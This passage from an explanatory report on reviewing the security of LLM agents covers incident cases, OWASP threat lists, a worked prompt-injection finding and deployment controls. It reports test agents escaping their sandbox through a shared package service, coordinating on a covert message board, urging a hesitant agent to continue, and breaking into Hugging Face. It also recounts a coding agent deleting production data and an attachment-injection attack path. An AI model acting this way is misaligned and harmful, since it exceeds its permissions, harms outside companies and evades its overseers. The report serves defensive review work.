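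The last case is much larger. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations, announced that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack to an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing them when the attack happened.

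OpenAI describes in its technical report how this happened. It was testing how well its models could attack software, using a set of exercises called ExploitGym. To see the models' full abilities, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its commercial products have. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated computers without direct internet access, but they could download software packages through a service called Artifactory, which OpenAI ran internally and which had internet access.

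Some agents got stuck on their exercises and began to look for the answers elsewhere. They exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They also used Artifactory as a message board, where agents that were supposed to work separately shared what they had found. On 10 July, one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already public and posted them for the others. The next day, agents uploaded a malicious dataset, and the flawed code that processed it revealed secrets from Hugging Face's servers. Agents eventually ran their own commands on 41 of these servers. They gained administrative access across several groups of machines less than 13 hours after the first such command.

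The confirmed losses include production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later finding that the only customer content accessed was five datasets, which seem connected to the exercises and their solutions. Elastic, a security vendor, attributes this finding to Hugging Face. The agents also read some operational records about customers' searches. This is less customer data than one might expect from such a deep intrusion, probably because the agents were looking for answers rather than anything they could sell.

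The agents had little to gain from the break-in, even judged by their own aims. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 exercises had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the exercises discussed on the message board. Many agents continued the break-in although they already had an answer. They believed the scoring software would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not.

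The agents influenced one another in a way that resembles prompt injection, although no outsider planted text to cause any of this. In OpenAI's account, one agent wrote in its reasoning that its task did not include harming real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A reviewer should therefore list other agents as sources of untrusted text, even if they belong to the same company.

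Two companies could have run an ordinary review that might have caught this incident. At Hugging Face, the relevant weaknesses were familiar. Software ran code hidden in an uploaded file, and credentials gave an intruder too much access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the fixes are familiar too, such as granting fewer permissions, using credentials that expire quickly, and isolating anything that executes code. On this view, only the attacker's speed and autonomy were new.

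That argument is mostly persuasive for Hugging Face, but less so for OpenAI. The sandbox had no direct route to the internet, and a package service needs one. Each arrangement was reasonable alone, but a review that approved them separately would have missed what they allowed together. OpenAI now says that blocking direct access is not enough when agents can exploit a shared service. A careful ordinary reviewer might have objected to the Artifactory credential that many workloads shared. OpenAI removed it in early July, after agents had used it to become administrators. No reviewer could have listed flaws that nobody had yet discovered. More importantly, a reviewer usually asks what a program needs and whether the network provides it, and does not expect the program to spend days looking for a way out.

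Better monitoring would not have been enough either, because the existing monitoring partly worked. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent use the message board and reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to the ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The people responding in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Security reviews ordinarily cover incident response, but a reviewer would have had to ask specifically who can stop an agent,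 and on what evidence.

OpenAI's account has had some outside scrutiny. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on a total of six days at OpenAI's premises. Two of the three investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, so the account of the missed warning in May comes from OpenAI's own investigation.

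A company that buys a help-desk agent should not assume that the agent will behave like this. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype, and its task was to break into software. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that the instructions and harness from its commercial products made such attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer. That figure was produced by the vendor after the incident, and if the original rate was high, a hundredth of it may still be too high. Still, it suggests that a reviewer should assess the model together with the harness the company will use.

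### How common such failures are

Six cases chosen for their variety and good documentation can't show how often each kind of failure happens. Nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble over the same period, so nobody can calculate a failure rate. The cases also came to light in different ways. Researchers look for prompt injection flaws and publish what they find, so demonstrations are plentiful. A theft from hundreds of companies attracts investigators, but a single fraudulent refund issued by a help-desk agent may never be recorded as an incident.

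It is therefore risky to conclude from these cases that attacks through content are rare, although neither of the two cases involving them led to a confirmed loss. The cases do give reviewers good reason to keep checking tokens and permissions, because ordinary weaknesses like these contributed to all four cases with real damage.

Hindsight also makes the checks look more effective than they are, because once a reviewer knows that a token was the problem, the question about tokens stands out from the hundreds of others in a questionnaire. The same question would have raised doubts about many integrations that never caused any harm. Judging a check would require knowing how often it gives a false alarm and how often it prevents an incident, but prevented incidents leave no reports. The last column of the table is therefore a judgement about what a typical review includes, not about whether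 the review would have succeeded.

| Case | Known harm | Cause | Check that would have applied | Part of an ordinary review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, 2025 | None; Microsoft reported no exploitation | An outsider's email could steer an assistant that had private data and a way to send it out | Test whether incoming email can make the assistant disclose data | No |
| Malicious GitHub issue, 2025 | None; researchers' demonstration | Public text steered an agent that could also read private code | Consider public input and private access together; limit the credential to one repository | Only the limit on the credential |
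| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Bulk theft of Salesforce data | An attacker used stolen tokens | Narrow the permissions; ask how the vendor protects and revokes tokens | Yes |
| Vercel and Context.ai, April 2026 | Theft of some customers' settings and credentials | An attacker entered through an outside product that one employee used | List and approve outside applications connected to company accounts | Yes, if reviewers know of the product |
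| Replit, July 2025 | Deletion of live data, which the user recovered | A coding agent could write to the production database | Separate development from production; test recovery | Yes |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Theft of credentials, code and some data | Agents under test escaped through a shared service and broke into another company | Test the isolation as if the agent were an attacker; decide beforehand who stops it | In part |

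## What does an LLM security risk review cover?

An LLM security risk review is a structured assessment of the threats specific to a system built on a large language model. It is done alongside the ordinary review, whose checks on tokens, permissions and suppliers would have applied in all four of the incidents that did real damage. No standard procedure exists yet. A sensible order is to establish who runs each part of the agent, list what it can read and do, diagram how text and authority move through it, go through the known threats, rate them, and record the risk that remains after controls.

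### Who runs the agent

Suppose the shop rents Agent B from the company that makes its help-desk software. That company runs the harness and the email tool, and pays a model developer to run the model. The shop built the lookup and refund tools itself, because they connect to its database and payment system. Three organisations run parts of Agent B, and none of them can inspect all of it.

OpenAI distinguishes enterprise-managed agents from platform-managed ones. The company using an enterprise-managed agent controls the agent's runtime environment, credentials and access, while a model provider only runs the model and processes the text it receives. With a platform-managed agent, a provider operates the platform and the harness, so it takes on much of the responsibility for infrastructure and for keeping customers' data separate. The customer still decides who may use the agent, which data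 and applications it can reach, what authority it has, and when a person must approve an action.

Agent B is platform-managed, but the vendor does not become responsible for the shop's own lookup tool when the vendor's harness calls it. OpenAI says the same of mixed arrangements in general. It also warns that a harness isolates an agent from other systems only if someone has set up that isolation. A reviewer who hears that the vendor "runs the agent in its own environment" should therefore ask what that environment prevents the agent from doing.

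Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* divides responsibility more finely, among model developers, deployers, suppliers of tools and harnesses, the outside sites and services that agents interact with, and users. For example, developers have to keep working on defences against prompt injection, while deployers can isolate the agent, restrict its access and monitor it. The forum is an association of large AI developers, which have an interest in spreading responsibility. Its division is still useful because each party controls different things. The shop can't retrain the model, but it can make its lookup tool block certain requests. A reviewer should record who can change each control, because a finding assigned to anyone else will probably stay open.

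Some agents never appear on a request form because vendors add them to products the company already uses. OWASP (2025), a community that publishes free security guidance, quotes Keren Katz, a co-leader of its work on agents, as saying that companies often don't realise agents are running in their environments. Katz also works for a security vendor, but the claim is plausible. For example, a company may have approved a help-desk product when it only stored tickets, and the product may now be able to answer them.

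A review therefore needs a way to find such agents. OpenAI recommends an inventory of every pilot and production agent, with its owner, its purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. Reviewers can also ask vendors which AI features they plan to add. UpGuard's *HECVAT 4 compliance checklist* (2026), based on the questionnaire that American colleges use, covers AI features planned for the next 12 months and whether a customer can turn AI features off for the whole organisation or for individual users. If the shop can't turn off the new feature, it may have to reconsider the whole product.

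### What the agent can read and do

The inventory of a single agent starts with its inputs. Agent B's inputs are tickets, attachments, public web pages, whatever its tools return, and any notes it has left in customer records. The inventory then covers the data the agent can read, which may be much more than it needs. If the lookup tool can open every customer's record, the inventory should list all of them, even though Agent B normally opens one per ticket.

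The reviewer should list each action a tool can perform, with its expected effect and the person responsible for it. OpenAI points out that searching tickets, changing records, sending messages outside the company and administering a service carry different risks, although one connector may offer all four. An entry such as "help-desk connector, approved" would not show which of these actions the connector allows.

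For each credential, the reviewer records what it gives access to, how long it lasts and on whose behalf it is used. OpenAI suggests asking which services a thief could reach with a stolen token, which would have helped Drift's customers. With an agent, the reviewer should also ask what someone could do by misleading the program that legitimately holds the token. The shop's lookup tool uses one service account that can read all customer records, which looks normal because a human clerk has the same access.

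The inventory also lists the model, its version and the company that runs it. ProcessUnity, which runs an exchange for vendor assessments, planned a question for March 2026 on whether the vendor logs every model version and documents the changes. The University of Illinois' *Cybersecurity, Large Language Model (LLM) Code Review Discussion Questions* includes a question on how often the model receives updates. These questions are reasonable because a help-desk vendor could switch to a cheaper model without changing anything the shop can see. OpenAI recommends a bill of materials for each agent, which lists the software behind it and gives evidence of where that software came from.

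### Drawing the data flow

College reviewers already ask vendors for a diagram that traces data through every component. For Integration A, that diagram would show nearly everything. For an agent, OpenAI also wants it to show the authority path, meaning whose permission the agent uses at each step and what can influence that use.

Suppose a customer uploads a PDF with a complaint. The harness extracts the text and sends it to the model with the company's instructions. The model outputs a request for a customer record, and the harness calls the lookup tool, which opens the record with the service account. The record goes back to the model, which then writes an email and chooses a recipient. The email tool sends the email.

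An ordinary data-flow diagram would show a customer record moving from the database to the help desk, as the shop intended. Adding the authority path shows that a stranger's PDF can influence which record Agent B opens and where it sends the contents. It also shows that ordinary code could intervene at two points, when the agent looks up the record and when it sends the email. OpenAI advises starting with separate components, such as credentials, the execution environment and tools, because that is easier than modelling a broad system all at once. That seems right for a first draft, but the reviewer then has to follow at least one complete path, since this problem is not visible in any single component.

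The threat model should separate what an agent might attempt from what it could complete. In an example from OpenAI, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository tells the agent to install an unapproved package and disable a security test. The agent may try to do both, but the repository's rules block the unsafe changes. The agent also has permission only to propose code, not to merge it into the product. Someone may waste an hour reading a bad proposal, but the change does not reach production.

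### The lists of threats

Reviewers can then compare the diagram with published lists of threats. The best-known come from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, whose earlier top-ten lists are a common baseline for web security. OWASP released a top ten for agents in December 2025, after input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The meanings in the table follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, and the examples are invented.

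| Entry | Meaning | Example with Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted text redirects the agent's goal or plan | An attachment sends Agent B looking for another customer's record |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in a harmful way | Agent B pays a $600 claim as three refunds of $200 |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits authority that the agent holds or inherits | A customer gets Agent B to reveal staff-only notes |
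| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker compromises an outside agent, tool or update | A new version of the email tool copies messages to a stranger |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or triggers code that should not run | Opening an attachment starts a program hidden in it |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored information affects later decisions | A made-up approval stays in Agent B's notes |
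| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges or alters messages between agents | A message that seems to come from a fraud-checking agent clears a refund |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through agents, tools and workflows | A false recall entered by Agent B makes a stock-control agent cancel orders |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve something harmful because they trust the agent | A supervisor approves a refund after reading Agent B's false summary |
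| 10. Rogue agents | The agent drifts, or an attacker compromises it, and it acts outside its purpose | Agent B closes difficult tickets unanswered to shorten the queue |

The categories overlap. An attachment that gets Agent B to send out someone else's record involves at least goal hijack and privilege abuse, and a reviewer could reasonably file it under either. A category's position in the list is also a poor guide to its importance for a particular agent. If Agent B never communicates with other agents, the reviewer can record that insecure communication between agents does not apply, and why. The note will be useful if the vendor later adds a second agent.

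The lists are less reliable for explaining what went wrong in an incident. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) matches real cases to six of its ten entries. EchoLeak fits well under goal hijack. The paper puts the GitHub attack under supply chain vulnerabilities, although nobody had tampered with GitHub's server and the attacker only wrote a public issue. It also puts the Replit deletion under rogue agents. That may describe the agent's behaviour, but the most useful repair was to separate development from production data, which a reviewer looking only for signs of a rogue agent might not think of.

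OWASP also has an older list for applications built on language models, with or without tools. OWASP (2026) published a new edition in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection is still first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The remaining seven, in order, are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings (the numerical form in which many systems store text for search), and improper output handling.

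Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, means a model has more functions, permissions or freedom than its job requires, so a mistaken or manipulated output can do damage. Unbounded consumption, which rose from tenth to sixth, means someone can run up costs or disrupt the service by making the model do too much work, for example by sending Agent B thousands of long attachments. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* notes that the entry on prompt injection now also covers attacks that persist in memory and the damage an agent can do after a successful injection. The entry on leaks of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) now covers leaks of any hidden context the application uses.

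For the new edition, OWASP compared practitioners' votes with records of thousands of incidents. The most striking disagreement was over prompt injection, which would not have made the top ten on incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP's explanation is that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. This is plausible, but the database can't confirm it, since the records would look the same if few attackers had tried. Misinformation ranked far higher in the incident records than in the votes. A reviewer who thinks only about attackers might overlook this risk, which for Agent B could include confidently telling customers about a refund policy that doesn't exist.

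MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, arranges attackers' methods by what the attacker is trying to achieve at each stage, such as getting in, staying in and taking data out. After identifying a kind of weakness from OWASP's lists, such as "goal hijack", a reviewer can use ATLAS to turn it into a sequence of steps and look for one that a control could block. ATLAS also gives testers and the people who monitor the logs a common vocabulary. OpenAI recommends using it with MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue, which covers attacks on ordinary computer systems. The Hugging Face intrusion shows why a reviewer might need both.

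None of these lists is complete. OpenAI's table of failures includes tampering with controls and audit records, which has no separate entry in OWASP's list for agents. If Agent B can edit the notes that investigators would rely on, the reviewer should record that as a threat even if it is hard to classify.

### Rating likelihood and impact

Most security teams rate a threat by its likelihood and impact. For an agent, impact is usually easier to rate. Reviewers can start with the maximum completed effect described by OpenAI, which also suggests asking which outcomes are irreversible, costly, regulated or hard to detect. A wrong $45 refund costs little and the shop can often recover it, but an email disclosing a customer's address can't be undone, and the shop may have to report it to a regulator.

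OpenAI offers no scale for likelihood, and a precise one would be hard to justify. If Agent B received 20 independent malicious attachments a year, the chance of at least one success would be about 18% at a success rate of 1% per attempt, and about 64% at 5%. The shop knows neither the number of attempts nor the success rate, so it has no basis for a figure as precise as 37%.

A rating of low, medium or high is more honest, provided the reviewer gives reasons. Useful reasons include who can supply text to the model, how easily an attacker can try again, what the attacker would gain, and whether anything besides the model would block the attack. The absence of known incidents should count for little, because public records of prompt injection are poor.

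It also helps to rate the likelihood that someone misleads the model separately from the likelihood that the harmful action then goes through. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP advises designing the system on the assumption that attackers will eventually get past the model's instructions. On that assumption, the first likelihood is high for any agent that reads strangers' messages, and most of the useful work goes into lowering the second. The reviewer then rates the threat again with the enforced controls in place. An instruction telling Agent B never to disclose personal data might reduce failures, but it should not change the new rating much.

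### A complete finding

The record of a finding should let someone who was not at the review understand the problem, check it and know who has to act. The hypothetical finding below concerns the path from an attachment to an email.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | Text in an attachment can make Agent B email one customer's record to somebody else |
| Path | An outsider opens a ticket and attaches what looks like a warranty claim. Faint text in the PDF names another customer and asks for that customer's order history at an address given in the document. Agent B looks up the record and emails it. |
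| Cause | The lookup tool can read every customer's record. The email tool accepts any address the model supplies. Only Agent B's instructions tell it to keep customers' data apart. |
| Threat entries | Agents: goal hijack; identity and privilege abuse. Language models: prompt injection; sensitive information disclosure; excessive agency. |
| Likelihood | High. Anyone can open a ticket, and trying again costs nothing. |
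| Impact | High. The record contains a name, a home address and purchases. Nobody can recall the email, and nothing limits repeat attempts. |
| Evidence | Exported permissions of the service account; the email tool's definition; the log of a test with two dummy accounts, in which one account's record reached an outside mailbox |
| Required changes | The lookup tool opens only the record of the account that opened the ticket. The email tool sends only to that account's confirmed address. Ordinary code enforces both limits. |
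| Owners | The shop's integration team for the lookup tool; the help-desk vendor for the email tool; the head of customer service for the remaining risk |
| Remaining risk | Low likelihood, medium impact. Someone who has taken over a customer's account could still obtain that customer's record. Agent B's web access is another way out and needs its own finding. |
| Reopen if | Agent B gains another way to send data, or the lookup tool gains access to more records |

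The shop needs both changes. If it restricted only the email tool, the attacker could open a ticket from an ordinary customer account and receive the other customer's record at that account's confirmed address. If it restricted only the lookup tool, an attacker could send a poisoned document to an honest customer, who might forward it to the help desk. Agent B would then open the honest customer's record, which it is allowed to do, and email it to the attacker.

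The restriction on the lookup tool follows OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, which recommends that an action taken for a user run with that user's permissions, limited to those the action needs. For a similar attack on an agent that handles email, the Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting messages only from trusted senders, narrowing access to the inbox, or allowing replies only to approved recipients. A help desk has to accept messages from strangers, so only the last two would suit Agent B.

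One successful test with dummy accounts is enough for the evidence field to show that the path exists. It provides very little information about how often an attack would work, which a red team would need to measure. After the repair, the same test should confirm that the lookup tool refuses the request even when the model makes it. If the model ignores the attachment on the second attempt, the test hasn't checked the new limit, and the tester should call the tool directly.

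### Would a questionnaire have revealed it?

Reviewers of a rented agent get much of their information from the vendor's questionnaire, and the standard questionnaires now have sections on AI. Mitratech's *SIG 2024* says the SIG gained a domain for AI risk in its 2024 edition. Shared Assessments' *2026 SIG Workbook Updates* lists more material on AI governance and references to ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI. Mitratech's *SIG 2026* says the questionnaire now covers the whole life of an AI system, from data collection and training to deployment and checks for bias. Mitratech sells software that includes the SIG, so it has an interest in promoting it, but its description suggests that much of the new material concerns how a vendor manages AI in general.

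The Cloud Security Alliance, which publishes the CAIQ, has a separate version for AI. It has 320 questions, which accompany 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One domain covers model security, including prompt injection, poisoning and protection of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The alliance also has separate guidance for model providers, application providers, cloud providers and customers, among others. That should help with an agent like Agent B, because the help-desk vendor can't answer on behalf of the model developer, and neither can answer on behalf of the shop.

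HECVAT 4 has 32 questions on AI, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0*, and vendors see them only if their earlier answers show that the questions apply. UpGuard's checklist paraphrases many of these questions, so they can be compared with the ordinary part of the same questionnaire. The last column of the table lists the questions a reviewer of Agent B would still need to ask.

| Subject | Ordinary item | AI item | Further question about Agent B |
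|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | A formal model governs access for users and staff | The language model has minimum privileges by default | Which records can each tool open, and for whom? |
| Input | The application validates data input | The vendor sanitises user input against prompt injection | Which attachments, web pages and tool results reach the model? |
| Actions | None specific to a model's choices | A person intervenes in high-risk actions; a limit applies to plug-in calls per input | Which actions count as high-risk, and what stops them without approval? |
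| Logs | Logs record logins, actions and network addresses | Logs record the user, date and action for AI-triggered events | What had Agent B read just before it acted? |
| Suppliers | The vendor lists companies with access to the data | The vendor vets outside AI providers and models | Who tells the shop when the model changes? |

The AI items are an improvement. A vendor that carefully answered the item on privileges might notice that Agent B can open every record. But the vendor could also answer yes, because Agent B's access is no wider than a clerk's. A confident yes to the item on sanitising input may mean only that the vendor has installed a filter, and no filter catches every wording.

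Some questionnaires labelled "AI" include few questions about agents. Vanta's *30+ due diligence questions to ask AI vendors in a security review* (2025) has sample questions on training data, bias, drift in a model's accuracy and human oversight, among other subjects, but none asks which tools the system can call or what it can change. These questions would suit a program that predicts which customers will leave, but they would not lead to the finding about Agent B.

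### Evidence instead of assurances

Even with better questions, vendors would still write the answers. IntuitionLabs' *AI vendor security assessment*, written for drug companies, observes that the buyer usually has no practical way to test an individual answer. The answers can also be ambiguous. Rescana explains that the ordinary CAIQ has one question per control, which the vendor answers with yes, no or not applicable, with space for a justification. A yes to "do you restrict the agent's access?" could mean that the database enforces a strict limit, or only that the agent's instructions ask it to limit its own access. Answers can also become outdated, because vendors need to complete the questionnaire only once a year, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *HECVAT 4* (2025), and an agent may gain several tools in that time.

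Reviewers learn more from a questionnaire if they reject vague answers. Purdue University's *AI Use Case Vendor Questionnaire* (2026) tells respondents to back phrases such as "human in the loop" with a specific role, control or piece of evidence. A vendor with no formal procedure yet should describe the one it plans and how it will check that the procedure works. For Agent B, a useful answer would specify who approves an email, what that person sees before approving it, and what the harness does if nobody responds. Even a precise answer may describe a weak control, because people may click through approval requests without reading them, as the Frontier Model Forum warns.

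For the claims that matter most, a reviewer can ask for something to inspect:

- If the vendor says that access is minimal, an export of the permissions shows what the credentials can actually open.
- If it says that the agent can use only approved tools, the tool definitions show each available action and the values the model can choose, such as an email recipient.
- If it says that people approve sensitive actions, a test account lets the reviewer try one without approval.
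- If it says that it can reconstruct an incident, a log from a test run should connect the attachment to the lookup and the email.

OpenAI also suggests asking suppliers of outside tools for their threat models and past security audits. A red-team report or an independent audit can add evidence that the customer couldn't easily collect, but the reviewer has to check that it covers the version and configuration under review. The Cloud Security Alliance distinguishes self-assessments from third-party audits in its public registry, but a hurried reader could confuse them because both appear under the same programme.

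A vendor may refuse some of these requests for good reasons. A full set of instructions or detection rules could help an attacker, and logs may contain other customers' data. The reviewer can ask for a demonstration with dummy accounts instead. If the vendor can't provide that, the reviewer should rate the threat as though the control did not exist, and see what the company can enforce itself. For example, the shop can make its own lookup tool refuse to open the wrong customer's record, even if it never learns how well the vendor's filter detects hidden text in a PDF.

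## What limits do reviewers set, and when must an agent be reviewed again?

Reviewers usually approve an agent on conditions, each of which should limit the damage from a particular failure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would seem to exclude Agent B, because it reads customers' records and pays out money. A company that deploys a riskier agent can still use their advice on deployment, which is to start the agent with little access and close supervision, give it more freedom as evidence accumulates, and take access back after failures. For its first month, for example, Agent B might only draft replies and refunds for a clerk to send.

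### Identity, credentials and authorization

If Agent B's lookup tool shares a service account with the shop's reporting software, nobody can tell which of the two made a strange query in the database's log, and disabling the account would also stop the reports. Reviewers therefore ask for each agent to have its own identity. The agencies recommend giving every agent its own cryptographic keys, listing it in a registry, and refusing access to any agent that isn't listed. Somebody also has to compare the registry regularly with the agents that are running. OpenAI adds that an agent should not use an employee's identity, even when it works for that employee. The records should identify both the agent and the employee.

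Short-lived credentials limit how long a thief can use them. In the Drift case, the attacker exported data with stolen tokens for at least ten days. OpenAI describes an arrangement in which each task gets its own token, tied to the agent and to whoever started the task. The harness exchanges that token for narrower credentials, each valid briefly for one system and one kind of action. A separate credential manager keeps them out of the text the model reads, so an injection can't make the model repeat them. None of this helps if someone misleads the agent while its credential is valid, and a thief who takes over the service that issues credentials can request more.

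For that reason, the affected system should check for itself whether each request is allowed. OpenAI advises placing a control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so the payment system should refuse an excessive refund whatever Agent B or its harness sends. The agencies want this check on every request, not only when the agent starts.

The check should also cover the permissions of the person making the request. In one of the agencies' hypothetical cases, a company gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider from outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. A server that also checked the insider's permissions would have blocked the deletion.

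OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls, such as a payment limit, from advisory ones, such as a second model that looks for suspicious requests. An advisory check can flag what a person should look at, but it shouldn't be the only protection against an action that must never happen automatically. The agencies suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderately risky action. That may catch some mistakes, but agents built on the same model could all be misled by the same text, so a reviewer should not treat their votes as independent.

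### Tools, destinations and isolation

Every unnecessary tool adds something an attacker could make the agent do. The agencies recommend keeping a list of approved tools and versions and checking it regularly. OpenAI suggests routing tool calls through a gateway that checks them against the list, so that an agent can't use a tool it finds unless that tool is approved.

Restricting where an agent can send data limits leaks. Meta gives the example of a travel assistant that may open only web addresses returned by trusted sources, never ones it has constructed itself. This would prevent it from leaking a customer's phone number by hiding it in a web address. Similarly, reviewers can restrict who an email tool can send messages to.

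Isolating an agent in a sandbox keeps a failure from spreading by limiting which files, networks and other programs the agent can affect. The agencies also want the agent to have no write access to its own logs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent can also escape through a permitted connection, as OpenAI's test agents did through a package service that their sandbox was meant to reach. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of every service an agent can contact from inside its sandbox.

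### Approval, logs and the means to stop

Human approval is for actions that would be damaging or hard to reverse if the agent were wrong. The agencies' examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records. They say that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. The approver also needs enough information to decide. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. For example, a supervisor can check "Refund $140 for order 5521 because of a photograph attached to the ticket" more easily than "Agent B wants to use the payment tool".

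Logs should let someone trace an effect back to its cause. OpenAI's minimum for these logs includes who started the task, which agent did it, the relevant context and policy, the tool and destination, any approvals or refusals, and what changed as a result. For a refund by Agent B, the log would link the customer, the ticket and attachments, the request, the check on the amount, and the payment.

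Logging more can have drawbacks. The agencies warn that agents produce large, repetitive logs in which important events are hard to find. OpenAI points out that stored prompts create privacy obligations, and recommends keeping references and decisions while minimising sensitive content. The shop could record an attachment's identifier instead of its text, provided it keeps the attachment for as long as the log.

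Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate operations. OpenAI explains that ending a task may leave a valid token in another service, while revoking a credential does not stop work already in progress. Agent B could still email a customer record it had already read after the shop revoked its access to those records. If the vendor stopped Agent B, a thief with a copied token could still open records. The shop controls its own lookup and refund tools but not the harness, so it needs either a way to stop the agent itself or a vendor contact who can do so, including at night. OpenAI recommends practising the response before giving an agent broad autonomy, with drills that include a compromised tool and an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

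### The Agents Rule of Two

Few companies will apply every condition with equal strictness. Meta's Agents Rule of Two helps a reviewer decide where strictness matters most. It covers three properties:

- [A] The agent can process untrustworthy input.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change things or communicate with the outside.

Under Meta's rule, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of these three properties within one session. If a task needs all three, a person has to approve the agent's actions, or the developers need another reliable way to validate them. Meta drew on Willison's trifecta and on a rule with a similar name to its own from Chromium, the open-source browser project. Meta intends its rule to apply until agents can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

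Meta gives a hypothetical example of each combination. The travel assistant has A and B, so a person confirms every booking. A research assistant that browses the web has A and C, so it works in an isolated browser with no stored logins. An internal coding agent has B and C, so its developers filter what it reads according to who wrote it. An agent can also change combinations during a session. It might start with A and C to search the internet, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

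The rule has several weaknesses. It doesn't distinguish a $5 refund from a $5 million transfer, since both change something. An agent that keeps notes between sessions may also carry an attacker's text into a new session, which is supposed to be a clean start. Meta acknowledges that a user may blindly confirm a warning, and that waiting for a person is impractical for some of agents' background work. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to older principles such as minimal permissions.

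### Agent B with limits

As the shop first set it up, Agent B has all three properties, and nine paths lead from an outsider's text to a consequential effect. Suppose the shop's reviewer approves it on six conditions:

- Agent B can't open web pages.
- It can only draft changes to customer records, and a clerk approves or rejects each draft.
- A supervisor approves every refund above $50.
- Agent B can issue 20 refunds a day without approval. After that, a supervisor approves all of them.
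- It can email only the ticket's sender, at the confirmed address of the account that opened the ticket.
- It can read only that sender's record.

Ordinary code enforces each of these limits. For example, the lookup tool takes the customer's number from the help-desk system, and the model cannot supply a different one. The refund tool counts refunds across all tickets, so opening more tickets does not help an attacker.

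| Where the outsider's text is | Refund | Email | Changed record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket | No approval up to $50, 20 times a day | No approval, but only to the sender | A clerk must approve |
| Attachment | No approval up to $50, 20 times a day | No approval, but only to the sender | A clerk must approve |
| Web page | Closed | Closed | Closed |

Four paths still need no approval. Two of them lead to refunds, which together can cost at most $1,000 a day (20 × $50). The daily total previously had no cap.

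Even with these limits, someone who finds a false claim that works could collect $1,000 every day, or $30,000 in a month. The shop should therefore investigate if Agent B keeps reaching its daily limit. A dishonest customer could split a $600 claim into 12 refunds of $50 unless the refund tool also has a limit for each order. An attacker could use up the 20 refunds every morning just to make honest customers wait. The $1,000 limit does not include refunds that a supervisor approves by mistake.

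Someone who has taken over a customer's account can still get that customer's record. An honest customer might also forward a fraudulent letter and ask whether it is real. If the letter misleads Agent B, the agent's reply could repeat the fraudster's phone number under the shop's name. Agent B could also invent a refund policy without an attacker being involved.

Agent B also becomes less useful. It can no longer check a manufacturer's website for recalls, so somebody at the shop has to maintain a list.

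Even with these limits, Agent B does not satisfy the Rule of Two, because it still reads strangers' text, accesses private data, and sends money and email without supervision. Meta's rule is meant to prevent the most serious consequences of prompt injection, and a reviewer could reasonably argue that a $50 refund is not one of them. But the reviewer should record this as a risk that a named manager has accepted, not as compliance.

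### Whether people read what they approve

Two of the nine paths now depend on a clerk noticing a bad change to a record, and the larger refunds depend on a supervisor. These checks only help if the clerk and supervisor read the requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in its coding agent. By itself, this is weak evidence that people approve requests without reading them, because most of the requests were probably harmless.

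The same article describes a more informative experiment, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 testers to do coding work with the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command only 13.6% of the time. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

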